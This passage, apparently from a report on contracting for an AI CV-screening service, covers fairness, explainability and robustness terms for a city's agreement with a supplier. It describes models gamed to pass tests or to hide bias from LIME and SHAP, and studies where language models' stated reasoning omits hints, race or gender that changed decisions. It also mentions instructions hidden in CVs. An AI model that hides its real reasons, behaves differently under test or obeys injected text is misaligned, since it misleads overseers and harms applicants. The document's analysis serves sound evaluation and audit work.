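| Shortlisted | 1,400 | 70 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 700 | 35 |
| True-positive rate | 70% | 70% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 28% | 14% |
| False-positive rate (unqualified people shortlisted ÷ all unqualified people) | 17.5% | 7.8% |

The service passes on true-positive rates and on precision. But the selection-rate ratio is 0.5, far below 0.8. This follows from the definitions:

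```
selection rate = share qualified × true-positive rate ÷ precision
```

If the last two terms are equal for both groups, they cancel, and the selection-rate ratio is 10% ÷ 20%. So a service that passes the first two tests must fail the third whenever the share of people who are qualified in the smaller group is less than four-fifths of the share in the larger group. Better software wouldn't help, since even the error-free service in the licence example had a ratio of 0.5.

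The supplier could raise the ratio to 0.8 and pass that test by shortlisting 112 people from the smaller group instead of 70. But only 50 people in that group are qualified, so the precision for the group would be at most 45%, against 50% for the larger group, and the service would fail on precision.

The false-positive rates are the subject of a well-known result. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, which is equal precision. Chouldechova showed that both could be right, using this equation, where p is the share of a group that reoffends (or, for the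 city, is qualified):

```
false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true-positive rate
```

With the city's figures, this gives false-positive rates of 0.25 × 1 × 0.7 = 17.5% for the larger group and 0.111 × 1 × 0.7 = 7.8% for the smaller one. If precision is equal but p differs, the two groups can't have both equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. In the COMPAS data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A false positive harms a defendant but helps a job applicant, so in the city's case the unqualified members of the smaller group could complain that they are less than half as likely to benefit from one. Their complaint is weaker than the one about COMPAS, and the city might reasonably decide to ignore false-positive rates.

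*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. It sets three conditions. Among people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, about 30% should turn out to be qualified. The average score of qualified people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of unqualified people. All three can hold together only if the scores predict perfectly or the two groups have the same share of qualified people. Even meeting them approximately requires near-perfect prediction or nearly equal shares. The proof covers any method of scoring, so the city couldn't avoid the problem by going back to human recruiters.

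Both results assume that the groups differ in how many people are qualified, and that someone can tell who is qualified. If the city believed that the two groups were equally qualified and that its records were biased, the conflict might disappear, but the parties would have to agree on both points before signing.

The city can still agree on a number with a supplier, but these results mean that no supplier can honestly promise to be fair on every accepted measure. Promising "fair" shortlists without naming a measure is dangerous for both sides because, as in the dispute over COMPAS, each would pick the metric that supported it.

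### Breaches by chance

Even after the parties have chosen a metric, a fair service can miss the target by luck. Suppose the service's true selection rate is 10% for both groups. In an average month it shortlists 500 of the 5,000 applicants in the larger group and 50 of the 500 in the smaller one. The ratio of the selection rates falls below 0.8 if the number shortlisted from the smaller group is less than 8% of the number from the larger group, which in an average month means fewer than 40.

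If each applicant's result is independent, the smaller group's number has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 6.7. The limit also varies with the larger group's results, so the difference between the number and the limit has a standard deviation of 6.9. The expected difference is 10, or 1.45 standard deviations. The chance that the number falls below the limit is 7.4% using a normal approximation and about 7.1% using an exact calculation.

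A supplier with a perfectly fair service would therefore have a 59% chance of at least one false breach a year. It would pay an average of about $8,500 a year in credits, and could raise its price to cover them. The damage to trust might matter more, because the city would be accusing its supplier of discrimination over a result caused by chance. If the city compared five groups of 500 with the larger one, at least one of them would fall below 0.8 in about 30% of months.

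Under the federal rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. Courts also consider sample size. The law firm Constangy describes a case in which a man's claim about a promotion process failed partly because the sample was too small. A contract that copied the 0.8 threshold without the exception would be stricter than the federal rule.

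Pooling several months of data reduces the noise. Another approach is to require 95% confidence that the true ratio is below 0.8 before the supplier has to pay. Both make an unfair service harder to detect. The table compares a fair service with one that selects 10% of the larger group and 7% of the smaller one, a true ratio of 0.7.

| Rule for a breach | Chance that a fair service breaches in a year | Chance of catching a true ratio of 0.7 |
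|---|---|---|
| Monthly ratio below 0.8 | 59% | 80% each month |
| Quarterly ratio below 0.8 | 2% | 93% each quarter |
| Monthly, with 95% confidence | 2% | 24% each month |
| Quarterly, with 95% confidence | Almost none | 43% each quarter |
| Yearly, with 95% confidence | Almost none | 90% each year |

The 2% breach rate that makes a plain quarterly ratio look best applies only to a service with a true ratio of exactly 1. A service with a true ratio of 0.85, which also meets the target, would breach in about 25% of quarters. Requiring 95% confidence before declaring a breach would cut that to about 1%. Pooling three months of data can also hide a sudden fault. If the service treated the groups equally for two months and then halved the smaller group's selection rate in the third, the quarterly ratio would still be about 0.83, which meets the target.

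A sensible compromise is to use the sensitive rule to start an investigation and to attach money to something less noisy.

The city might also encounter a different test of the same data. The federal office that polices government contractors mostly relied in its settlements on whether a gap exceeded two standard deviations, according to the consultancy DCI Consulting. With the city's volumes, that test would flag a monthly ratio below about 0.72 or a yearly ratio below about 0.92. A service with a ratio of 0.9 over a year would pass the four-fifths rule but fail the two-standard-deviation test, so the contract should specify which test applies.

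### Who knows the groups and the right answers

The city has to provide the group data, probably by asking applicants to fill in a voluntary form. Some will decline, and if 30% of each group did, the chance of a false breach under the monthly rule would rise from 7% to 11%. The result would also be biased if the service treated people who declined differently from those who answered. The supplier does not need to see the forms, and withholding them removes the easiest way for it to adjust results by group. However, the supplier would then have to rely on the city's calculations. An outside statistician could hold the data for both.

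US employers may soon have fewer official reasons to collect such data. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, voted 2–1 in July to end the yearly workforce reports it has required since 1966. Those reports count employees, so they wouldn't give the city a selection rate. A separate proposal matters more because it would end the duty to keep records that can be used to analyse selection by race, sex and ethnicity (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). If that duty goes, the contract itself should require the records.

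The right answers are harder to get. Precision is fairly easy to measure, because the city's recruiters read every shortlisted application and can record whether the person was qualified. To work out a true-positive rate, they also have to find the qualified people whom the service rejected. In one month they could reread all 500 applications from the smaller group and a random 500 from the larger one, without seeing what the service decided. At five minutes each, that would take 83 hours. They would find about 50 qualified people in one group and 100 in the other, enough to measure the gap in true-positive rates to within about 16 percentage points. Doing the same every month for a year would take about 1,000 hours and narrow the margin to about 4.5 points.

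Of the three metrics, equal true-positive rates probably come closest to what people mean by a fair chance. But a city is unlikely to spend six months of a recruiter's time measuring them.

### What the law lets a supplier change

In the United States, a supplier that is about to miss its ratio could break the law by moving a few people from the smaller group onto the shortlist. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-off scores, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Scoring CVs with software would probably count as a test. The supplier would instead have to change how it scores everyone, for example by dropping a criterion that has little to do with the job.

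The federal government now objects to more than that. Since 1971, Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, has covered "disparate impact", in which a neutral practice harms one group more than others. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, including the four-fifths rule, violated the Constitution. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

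A $10,000 credit for a low ratio creates the same kind of pressure. The Office of Legal Counsel treats a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so a supplier that retrained its model to raise the ratio might not be safe either. The opinion isn't a court ruling, and it doesn't address age discrimination. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of federal equal-opportunity agencies replied that the opinion relies on a solo concurrence in the New Haven case and ignores how the majority resolved the conflict. Still, an American city that attached a credit to a racial selection-rate ratio in 2026 would be exposing itself to a lawsuit.

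The city also faces a risk from the other side. The EEOC planned to finalize its withdrawal of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. The federal personnel office has removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules, according to NT Lakis, and federal guidance on adverse impact from AI hiring tools is no longer online, the National Law Review reports. But Title VII hasn't changed. As Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out, liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines, and rejected applicants and state agencies can still bring claims.

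So the city has good reason to keep measuring the ratio, but less reason to tie payments to it. The opinion allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination but requires proof that the practice itself caused the gap, and a supplier would want the same proof before paying. The contract should also state the 0.8 figure directly rather than refer to the federal guidelines, which could soon cease to exist.

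### Meeting the target without being fair

A supplier can raise the ratio without helping anyone. It could add 42 unqualified people from the smaller group to the shortlist of 70. The ratio would reach 0.8, but recruiters would reject all 42, and precision for the group would fall to 31%. The supplier could also reach 0.8 by cutting the larger group's shortlist from 1,400 to 875, which would remove 525 people without adding anyone from the smaller group.

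Combining different jobs in one ratio lets a supplier offset low selection rates in one job with high rates in another. Suppose half of each group's applications are for clerical jobs and half are for managerial jobs, and the service selects 10% of the larger group's applicants for each. It selects 40 of the smaller group's 250 applicants for clerical jobs but only 10 of the 250 for managerial jobs. The overall ratio is 1.0, but the ratio for managerial jobs is 0.4. Calculating a ratio for each type of job would prevent this, but the smaller samples would bring back false breaches. Yearly figures for each type of job would be a reasonable compromise.

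The selection rate also depends on which applications are counted. If the service discarded 100 of the smaller group's 500 applications as incomplete and then shortlisted 40 of the other 400, it could report a rate of 10%. The rate for all 500 applications is 8%.

Tracking precision would expose the first trick, and tracking shortlist size would expose the second. A supplier may find it hard to game several numbers at once, even if only one carries a credit.

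### Why a general supplier can't choose the metric

The seller of a general service can't know every use of it. Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023) show in *Out of Context* why that matters for choosing a metric. They tested tools from Amazon, Baidu, Face++ and Microsoft that estimate a person's age from a photograph. Amazon's tool was wrong by an average of seven to nine years for each of four racial groups, which looks roughly even, but by 16 to 20 years for people over 60. The comparison by race didn't show this difference by age, which would matter to a customer running a service for pensioners.

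Their study also has some encouraging evidence for buyers. They used Microsoft's automated tool to build models from three standard datasets, and the model it ranked best was sometimes less fair than the alternatives, by up to 12% on a measure of the gap in selection rates. Some of the fairer models were only slightly less accurate. A supplier can therefore improve fairness to some extent by looking for fairer models, which weakens the argument that it can't control the result.

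A recruitment service has a narrower purpose, but Lewicki and colleagues note that its supplier usually picks the fairness metric and hides the details. They cite an earlier review of these suppliers, in which every company that made concrete claims about fairness relied on the four-fifths rule. The rule is an American threshold that the US government is trying to abolish, and it has no equivalent in EU or UK statute or case law. Many of these companies have customers in the EU and the UK, so a European city that accepted its supplier's standard metric could end up using the American rule.

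The screening company and the city therefore have to choose the metric together, for the jobs the city is filling.

### Bias tests for language models

Another kind of measurement needs neither group data nor a list of qualified applicants. The tester copies a CV, changes only a detail that suggests the applicant's group, such as the name, and checks whether the service treats the two versions alike.

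Suppose the city submits 1,000 such pairs, and the service shortlists both versions or neither in 940 of them. In the other 60 it shortlists only one. If the name had no effect, each version would be picked about 30 times, with a standard deviation of 3.9. A result of 42 to 18 would be about three standard deviations from an even split, which is strong evidence of bias. The gap in shortlisting rates would be 2.4 percentage points. In one month of live applications, the same gap would be only about 1.7 standard deviations, because the applicants differ in many other ways.

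Language models add some noise of their own, which is why Wiggin recommends thresholds over one-off pass-or-fail tests. The city could measure this noise by submitting some CVs twice without changing them. If 50 in 1,000 of these also got two different answers, most of the 60 split decisions would be noise, although noise alone would still not explain why they favoured one version by 42 to 18.

A fairness test has to resemble the task the model will be used for. A model could do well on general bias tests, such as the LangBiTe ones in AgentSLA, and still mark down a CV because of the applicant's name. The federal neutrality requirement is even less relevant, since it concerns the political slant of a model's answers. The comparison also has to include more than names, because a school, a sports club or a gap in employment can suggest which group an applicant belongs to.

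Paired tests miss any unfairness that comes from the criteria. A service that required the licence would treat both versions of every CV identically and pass with a perfect score. The city therefore needs the ratio as well, at least as a warning.

### A draft fairness line

The following terms put the credit on the paired test and use the other metrics as information.

1. Each quarter, and before any change of model, the city submits 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in signs of group membership. The supplier owes a $10,000 credit if the results show, with 95% confidence, that the service favours either version by more than one percentage point.
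2. Each quarter the city calculates the selection-rate ratio for all jobs together, counting every application it receives. Once a year it does the same for each type of job. If a ratio is below 0.8, the supplier has 15 days to report the cause, with evidence. It owes $10,000 if it misses the deadline, and nothing for the ratio itself.
3. Once a year the city's recruiters reread 1,000 applications without seeing the service's decisions. The city gives the supplier the true-positive rate and precision for each group. No credit depends on them.
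4. The supplier does not receive applicants' group data and does not adjust scores or cut-offs by group.

In the example with 60 split decisions, the first term would require a credit at 42 to 18 but not at 41 to 19. A service that treated both versions alike would owe a credit by chance in about 1% of years. The term also meets most of the conditions that make uptime suitable for an SLA. The test is cheap, needs no judgement once the parties have agreed on the pairs, and concerns something the supplier controls. The term should also be safer under American law, because a supplier can pass only by treating both versions alike, so the credit gives the supplier no reason to favour a group.

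A supplier could try to recognise the test. Two almost identical CVs arriving together would be easy to spot, so the city should send them days apart, mixed in with real ones. The supplier could also run a better model during the test, which is why researchers have worked on cryptographic proofs of fairness.

These terms do little for small groups. A group with 50 applicants a month would fall below a ratio of 0.8 in about a third of months even if the service were fair, and combinations such as older women from one minority may be even smaller. The paired test can cover these groups, but only if somebody thinks to write pairs for them. The terms also don't help a disabled applicant who can't complete the online form, because that person is never counted.

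The biggest omission is a remedy for a gap that the city itself causes. If the report under the second term identifies the licence requirement as the cause, these terms do not require the city to change its advertisement.

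## Can an explanation be tested?

The fairness terms require the supplier to find the cause of a low selection-rate ratio. A rejected applicant may want to know why they were rejected. Both come under "explainability", a word that could commit the supplier to any of four things.

| Promise | What it provides | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A description of the system, its data and its tests | Compare it with an agreed list |
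| Reasons | The main factors in one decision | Check that they arrive on time and contain the agreed items |
| Fidelity | Reasons that match what the model actually computed | Change the inputs and see whether the result changes as the reasons predict |
| Comprehension | Reasons that the reader understands | Ask readers questions with known answers |

A supplier can keep one of these promises and break another. Suppose it tells an applicant that she was marked down for lacking a licence, when the service had marked her down for a gap in employment. That explanation is prompt and easy to understand, but wrong. A printout of every calculation in the model would be faithful, but no applicant could understand it.

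### One rejected applicant

Suppose the service scores applications from 0 to 100 and shortlists everyone with at least 45. A typical application scores 50. One applicant, who has no licence and a two-year gap in employment, scores 30. Feature attribution divides the missing 20 points between those two facts.

| Facts added to a typical application | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| No licence | 40 |
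| Two-year gap | 44 |
| Both | 30 |

SHAP, one of the two methods behind AgentSLA's interpretability metrics, adds the facts in every possible order and averages each fact's effect on the score. The missing licence lowers the score by 10 points if SHAP adds it first (50 to 40) and by 14 if it adds it second (44 to 30), so its share is 12. The gap lowers the score by 6 points if added first and 10 if added second, so its share is 8.

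LIME, the other method, makes altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the scores. It chooses the formula that minimises this sum over the copies, plus a penalty for complexity:

```
(model's score − formula's score)² × closeness to the original
```

If LIME used only the original and the two copies that each change one fact, it would put the licence at 14 points and the gap at 10. The formula would then predict 54 for someone with a licence and no gap, but the model gives 50. That four-point error is one measure of fidelity, and a contract could limit the average error over a set of altered applications.

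The applicant is most likely to ask what would have got her shortlisted, and neither method answers that. Both rank the licence first, but getting one would raise her score only to 44, which is still too low for the shortlist. She needs to know that she would have been shortlisted with a licence and no gap, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

### Disagreement and manipulation

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top factors, their order and whether each counted for or against the person. One resulting metric is the share of top factors that two explanations have in common. If two lists of five share three factors,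 the agreement is 0.6.

In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either settled disagreements between explanation methods by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. A contract could name one method, but that wouldn't show that the method was right. It could instead require a minimum level of agreement between methods, but *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement as something developers can adjust when they train a model, so a supplier could increase agreement without making its explanations more faithful.

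A dishonest supplier could deliberately hide a model's bias from LIME and SHAP. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues did this with models that decided purely by race or gender. Both methods test a model on altered copies of a record, which often look unlike real records. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these copies and send them to a harmless model, while real people's records still went to the biased one. The explanations then generally did not reveal the bias. Researchers were still working on defences in 2025 (*SHLIME*).

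Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a supplier doesn't need a trick to get the explanation it wants. They ran four explanation methods on the same model and the same person's record, and got markedly different explanations. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. A supplier that doesn't want to mention the employment gap can choose an explanation that leaves it out. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful when both sides want the same thing, as when engineers look for a bug, but not when their interests conflict. They add that an examiner who can query a system to check its explanations should test its decisions instead.

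The city and its supplier may well have the same interests when they are looking for a fault in March's shortlist. Those interests diverge once a $10,000 credit depends on the answer, which is a good reason not to tie credits to SHAP or LIME scores.

The argument is weaker when the explanation is a specific counterfactual. There may be 100 ways to complete the sentence "you would have been shortlisted if", but the city can check whether each is true by resubmitting the application with that change. Testing decisions directly also works better for finding discrimination than for telling an applicant why she was rejected.

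### Stated reasoning in language models

These studies used models that take a table of facts, such as age and income. A service built on a language model can have the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it decides. This text reads like an explanation, but it may not reflect what drove the decision.

The usual test adds a hint to a question, such as which answer the user seems to prefer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged 39.7% to 89.9% of the hints that had changed an answer. Earlier work had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

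A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. If the city's applicants see only the final answer, the 28.6% figure is the relevant one.

The score also depends heavily on the marking method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. If the city set a minimum of 80%, the supplier would pass with one method and owe $10,000 with either of the others. An SLA would have to name the marking method, including the version of any model it uses.

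The results for hiring are worse. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender and told them not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when those signs did.

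*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such omissions. One language model reads some of the CVs and lists factors that might matter. The system then writes versions of each CV with and without a factor and compares the decisions. It flags a factor that shifts decisions significantly but appears as a reason in at most 30% of the decisions that flipped. Across seven models and 1,336 CVs, it found effects of about three to five percentage points for gender and race, and one model favoured Spanish speakers by four points.

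The city could run this search itself, because the search needs only the service's inputs and outputs. But across hiring, loans and university admissions, about a third of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. Someone also has to decide whether a factor is improper, since Spanish, for example, may be useful in the job. The method is better for finding factors to investigate than for deciding whether the supplier owes a credit.

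When a model screens CVs, its stated reasoning may be especially likely to be unfaithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't reach the answer without it, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of reasoning to the difficulty of the task. A long proof probably requires intermediate steps, but Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model can easily produce a plausible justification for a hiring decision afterwards. A supplier's model could therefore score well for faithfulness on hard exam questions and still give applicants unfaithful reasons.

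### What the law requires

In the EU, a buyer may owe applicants an explanation whether or not its contract provides for one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have made that right more useful.

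The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank refused a woman a loan because of her score. The bank couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it, and SCHUFA said it had made no decision about her. In 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

The city's arrangement is similar. Its recruiters read only the shortlisted applications, so a low score from the supplier normally means rejection. If the supplier only processes data on the city's instructions, the duty to explain probably falls on the city, which needs information from the supplier to fulfil it.

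In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU decided how much a scoring company must explain to a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do this even if the process is complex. The company doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, and if it claims a trade secret, a court can examine the material in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*. The city's contract should therefore require the supplier to give disputed material to a court or regulator that asks for it.

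The word "actually" makes the court's test harder to meet with a language model. If the service's written reasons leave out a factor that changed the decision, passing them on to the applicant may not be enough.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers high-risk systems such as the screening service, and the applicant claims it from the organisation that uses the system.

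American law gives job applicants less. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send an adverse-action notice with specific reasons when they turn someone down, but it does not cover hiring. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers hiring when an employer relies on a report from an outside agency. It requires the employer to provide a copy of the report and a notice, but not to explain how it weighed the contents. State law may add to these duties.

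### Explanation as a contractual duty

In *The Contractual Governance of AI between the Public and Private Sectors*, D'Orazio argues that the bank in the SCHUFA case couldn't explain the score because its contract didn't require SCHUFA to provide the information. D'Orazio finds the same gap in the standard terms of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which don't promise customers the information needed to explain an output and restrict what customers may pass on to others. A screening company that builds on one of these providers' models could promise the city an explanation that it has no right to give.

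D'Orazio argues that Article 13 of the AI Act fills this gap for high-risk systems. The article requires the provider to supply information for interpreting the system's output, and D'Orazio reads this requirement as a mandatory term of the contract. A supplier that withheld the information would then be in breach even if the contract didn't mention it. Applicants would claim against the city, and the city would recover its loss from the supplier. This is a sensible way to divide the responsibility, but it is one scholar's reading, and the CJEU hasn't clearly decided whether a missing explanation is enough for damages. A city would therefore be safer with an express term in the contract.

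The European Commission's model clauses include an optional duty to explain decisions. Under Article 14, the supplier must help the city, on first request, to explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision. The supplier must also provide the information needed to show how the system produced the output, give the applicant a chance to verify this, and let the city disclose what the applicant needs. Another optional paragraph extends the duty to source code, datasets and the reasons for choosing the model.

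Most applicants would learn nothing from source code, and a supplier that rents its model from OpenAI couldn't provide it. The article also sets no deadline for a reply and no test of whether the explanation is right. The city should probably leave out the source code and ask for both.

Notes to Australia's model clauses, which D'Orazio also discusses, come closer to a testable term. They let the buyer ask for the key factors behind a result and for the changes to the input that would have produced a different one. The buyer can then make those changes and check whether the result differs.

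### Requiring an interpretable model

Another option is to buy a model that needs no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly, instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards.

The city's service could be a points system that gives four points for the licence and one for each year of experience, up to five, and shortlists everyone with at least six points. An applicant with three years' experience and no licence gets three points, and that calculation is the whole explanation. The city could recompute all 5,500 results in a spreadsheet, which would be as easy as checking uptime, and treat any mismatch as a breach.

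The main difficulty is getting the facts out of the CVs. If a language model extracts five facts from each application, it produces 27,500 a month, and a 1% error rate would make 275 of them wrong. Unlike a black-box score, these errors can be corrected by applicants if the city shows them the extracted facts, since they know whether they have a licence.

A points system may also be less accurate. The city could ask bidders to run both kinds of model on 1,000 applications that its recruiters have already assessed. If the black box agreed with the recruiters on 95% of them and the points system on 93%, choosing the points system would mean about 110 more disagreements a month. The city might reasonably accept those extra disagreements in return for exact explanations.

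Readable models have weaknesses too. Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to detect a model's mistakes. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this between parties with opposing interests. Applicants who know how the points are awarded may also exaggerate their experience, so recruiters would have to check every shortlisted applicant's claims.

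The points system is probably the better purchase for hiring bus drivers, since the job's main requirements are easy to list, but it would miss much of what matters in an application to be a press officer.

### A draft explainability line

If the city does buy a black box, it could use these terms.

1. The supplier explains a decision within two working days of the city's request, for at least 99% of requests each month. It owes a $10,000 credit if it misses this target.
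2. Each explanation lists the information the service used, the main factors against the applicant, the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, and the model version. An explanation that lacks any of these counts as late.
3. Each quarter the city picks 200 explained rejections at random, makes the stated change to each application and resubmits it to the same model version. The supplier owes $10,000 if the results show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 90% of these changes work.
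4. The city also changes details that the explanations didn't mention. If any of them shifts the results, the supplier has 15 days to investigate and correct its explanations.
5. Once a year, 100 volunteers each read an explanation and predict whether a changed version of that application would pass. If fewer than 70 are right, the supplier has 30 days to rewrite its explanations.

| Term | Is it objective? |
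|---|---|
| Delivery time | Yes |
| Required contents | Yes for whether each item is there, no for whether it is clear |
| Stated change reverses the result | Yes, once the parties agree how to edit an application |
| Unmentioned details | Partly, because someone chooses which details to change |
| Comprehension | Yes for the marking, no for the choice of readers and questions |

The third term adapts a test from *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026), which alters the factors a model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The supplier would owe the credit if 28 or more of the 200 changes failed. In any quarter, a supplier whose stated changes worked exactly 90% of the time would have about a 4% chance of owing the credit, compared with about 99% for one whose changes worked 80% of the time. If the supplier trained its model to pass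 the test, applicants would get more reliable advice.

A supplier could still cheat by listing so many improvements that almost any application would pass. The city should remove each stated change in turn and fail the explanation if the application still passes. For the applicant who scored 30, the correct explanation lists both the licence and the gap, because fixing only one leaves her below 45. To allow for noise, the city should also resubmit each application unchanged and replace any that now passes.

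The fourth term is necessary because a true explanation can be incomplete. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt that warns models against giving reasons that aren't their real ones and against leaving out anything that mattered to the answer. Making the stated changes can expose false reasons but not omissions. For example, an explanation could correctly state that a licence would have got an applicant shortlisted but omit that a different name would have too. The paired test in the fairness terms covers names and other signs of group membership, so this term can focus on details such as writing style or CV layout.

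The correct answers for the comprehension test should come from running the changed applications through the service, so that a clear but false explanation fails the test. Volunteers who guessed would get about 50 right and would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of reaching 70. The volunteers should include people who read in a second language or use a screen reader, because a standard explanation is less likely to work for them.

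## Can robustness be promised?

The parties cannot quantify a promise that the screening service is "robust" until they agree what the service must withstand. They set this out in a threat model, which lists the disturbances or attacks the promise covers and, for each attack, what the attacker wants, knows and can try.

NIST defines reliability as performing as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions", which is close to an outline of an SLA. Its definition of robustness refers only to varied circumstances, so a contract has to list which ones it covers. The chapter on metrics by Levene and colleagues covers explainability, privacy and fairness but not robustness, perhaps because nobody can choose a robustness metric before naming the disturbance.

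The city needs to cover three cases, and each has its own measure.

| Case | What changes | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The form of an application, but not what it says | Performance on altered copies |
| Drift | The applicants, the jobs or the model, over months | Comparison with a fixed baseline |
| Attack | Whatever the attacker chooses | Success rate of a stated kind of attacker |

The contract also has to specify how to classify borderline examples. Many applicants now use a chatbot to reword their CVs to match the job advertisement. If the new wording is true, the city should treat it as noise that the service is expected to handle. An instruction to the software hidden in a CV is an attack. A false claim to hold a licence is probably neither, since it would fool a recruiter too.

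### Noisy and unusual applications

For noise, the parties can agree on a set of alterations and measure how much of the service's performance survives them:

```
performance retained = accuracy on altered copies ÷ accuracy on originals
```

Suppose the service agrees with the city's recruiters on 950 of 1,000 past applications. The city then prints the applications, scans them slightly crooked and submits the scans. This time the service agrees with the recruiters on 920, so it has retained 920 ÷ 950, or 96.8%, of its performance.

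This ratio is a poor target by itself. A service that was right about only 700 originals and 690 scans would retain 98.6% of its accuracy. A service that rejected everyone would retain 100%, and it would agree with the recruiters 81% of the time if 19% of applicants were qualified, as in the licence example. A minimum accuracy on the altered copies, such as 92%, rules out both services.

Each alteration needs its own minimum. If nine alterations retained 99% and phone photographs retained 60%, the average would still be about 95%.

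A scan doesn't change what the applicant wrote, but rewording might. "Led a team of six" and "managed six people" mean much the same to a recruiter, but "helped to run a team of six" means something different. A recruiter could compare each reworded CV with the original and throw out the pairs that differ in meaning. At five minutes a pair, 1,000 pairs would take about 83 hours, but the city would only have to do it once.

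Alterations can't produce every unusual application. To find out how the service treats a career soldier or someone with a foreign degree, the city has to collect real examples, and it may have only 40 of them. With 40 applications and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. A sample that small can reveal a severe failure, but it is too imprecise to justify a service credit.

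The city can publish the list of alterations while keeping the applications secret. A supplier that trains its service to read crooked scans has done what the city wanted. The list also prevents the supplier from dismissing scans as "faulty input", which Microsoft's SLA would allow.

### When the applicants change

A drift measure needs a fixed baseline, which Jouneaux and Cabot's metric lacks. The city could instead compare a rolling three-month average with the average for the first three months after it accepted the service.

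Deciding who pays is harder when the applicants change. Suppose the service agrees with recruiters on 96% of experienced applicants and 88% of school leavers. At first, 10% of applicants are school leavers, so overall agreement is 95.2%. Then the city starts an apprenticeship scheme, the share of school leavers rises to 40%, and agreement falls to 92.8%. The service treats each kind of applicant as it did before. Weighting the new results by the original mix of applicants gives 95.2% again, so the supplier has done nothing wrong.

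Now suppose the state replaces the bus driver's licence with a new one, and the service marks down applicants who hold the new one. Agreement falls even after reweighting. But the service's score on the 1,000 past applications stays the same, because they all mention the old licence. Comparing the two scores helps to show why agreement fell.

| What changed | Score on past applications | Score on new applications, weighted by the old mix | Who bears the risk |
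|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Falls | Falls | The supplier, which owes a credit |
| The mix of applicants | Steady | Steady | The city, which pays for any retraining |
| The world, such as a new licence | Steady | Falls | The supplier, after 30 days to update the service |

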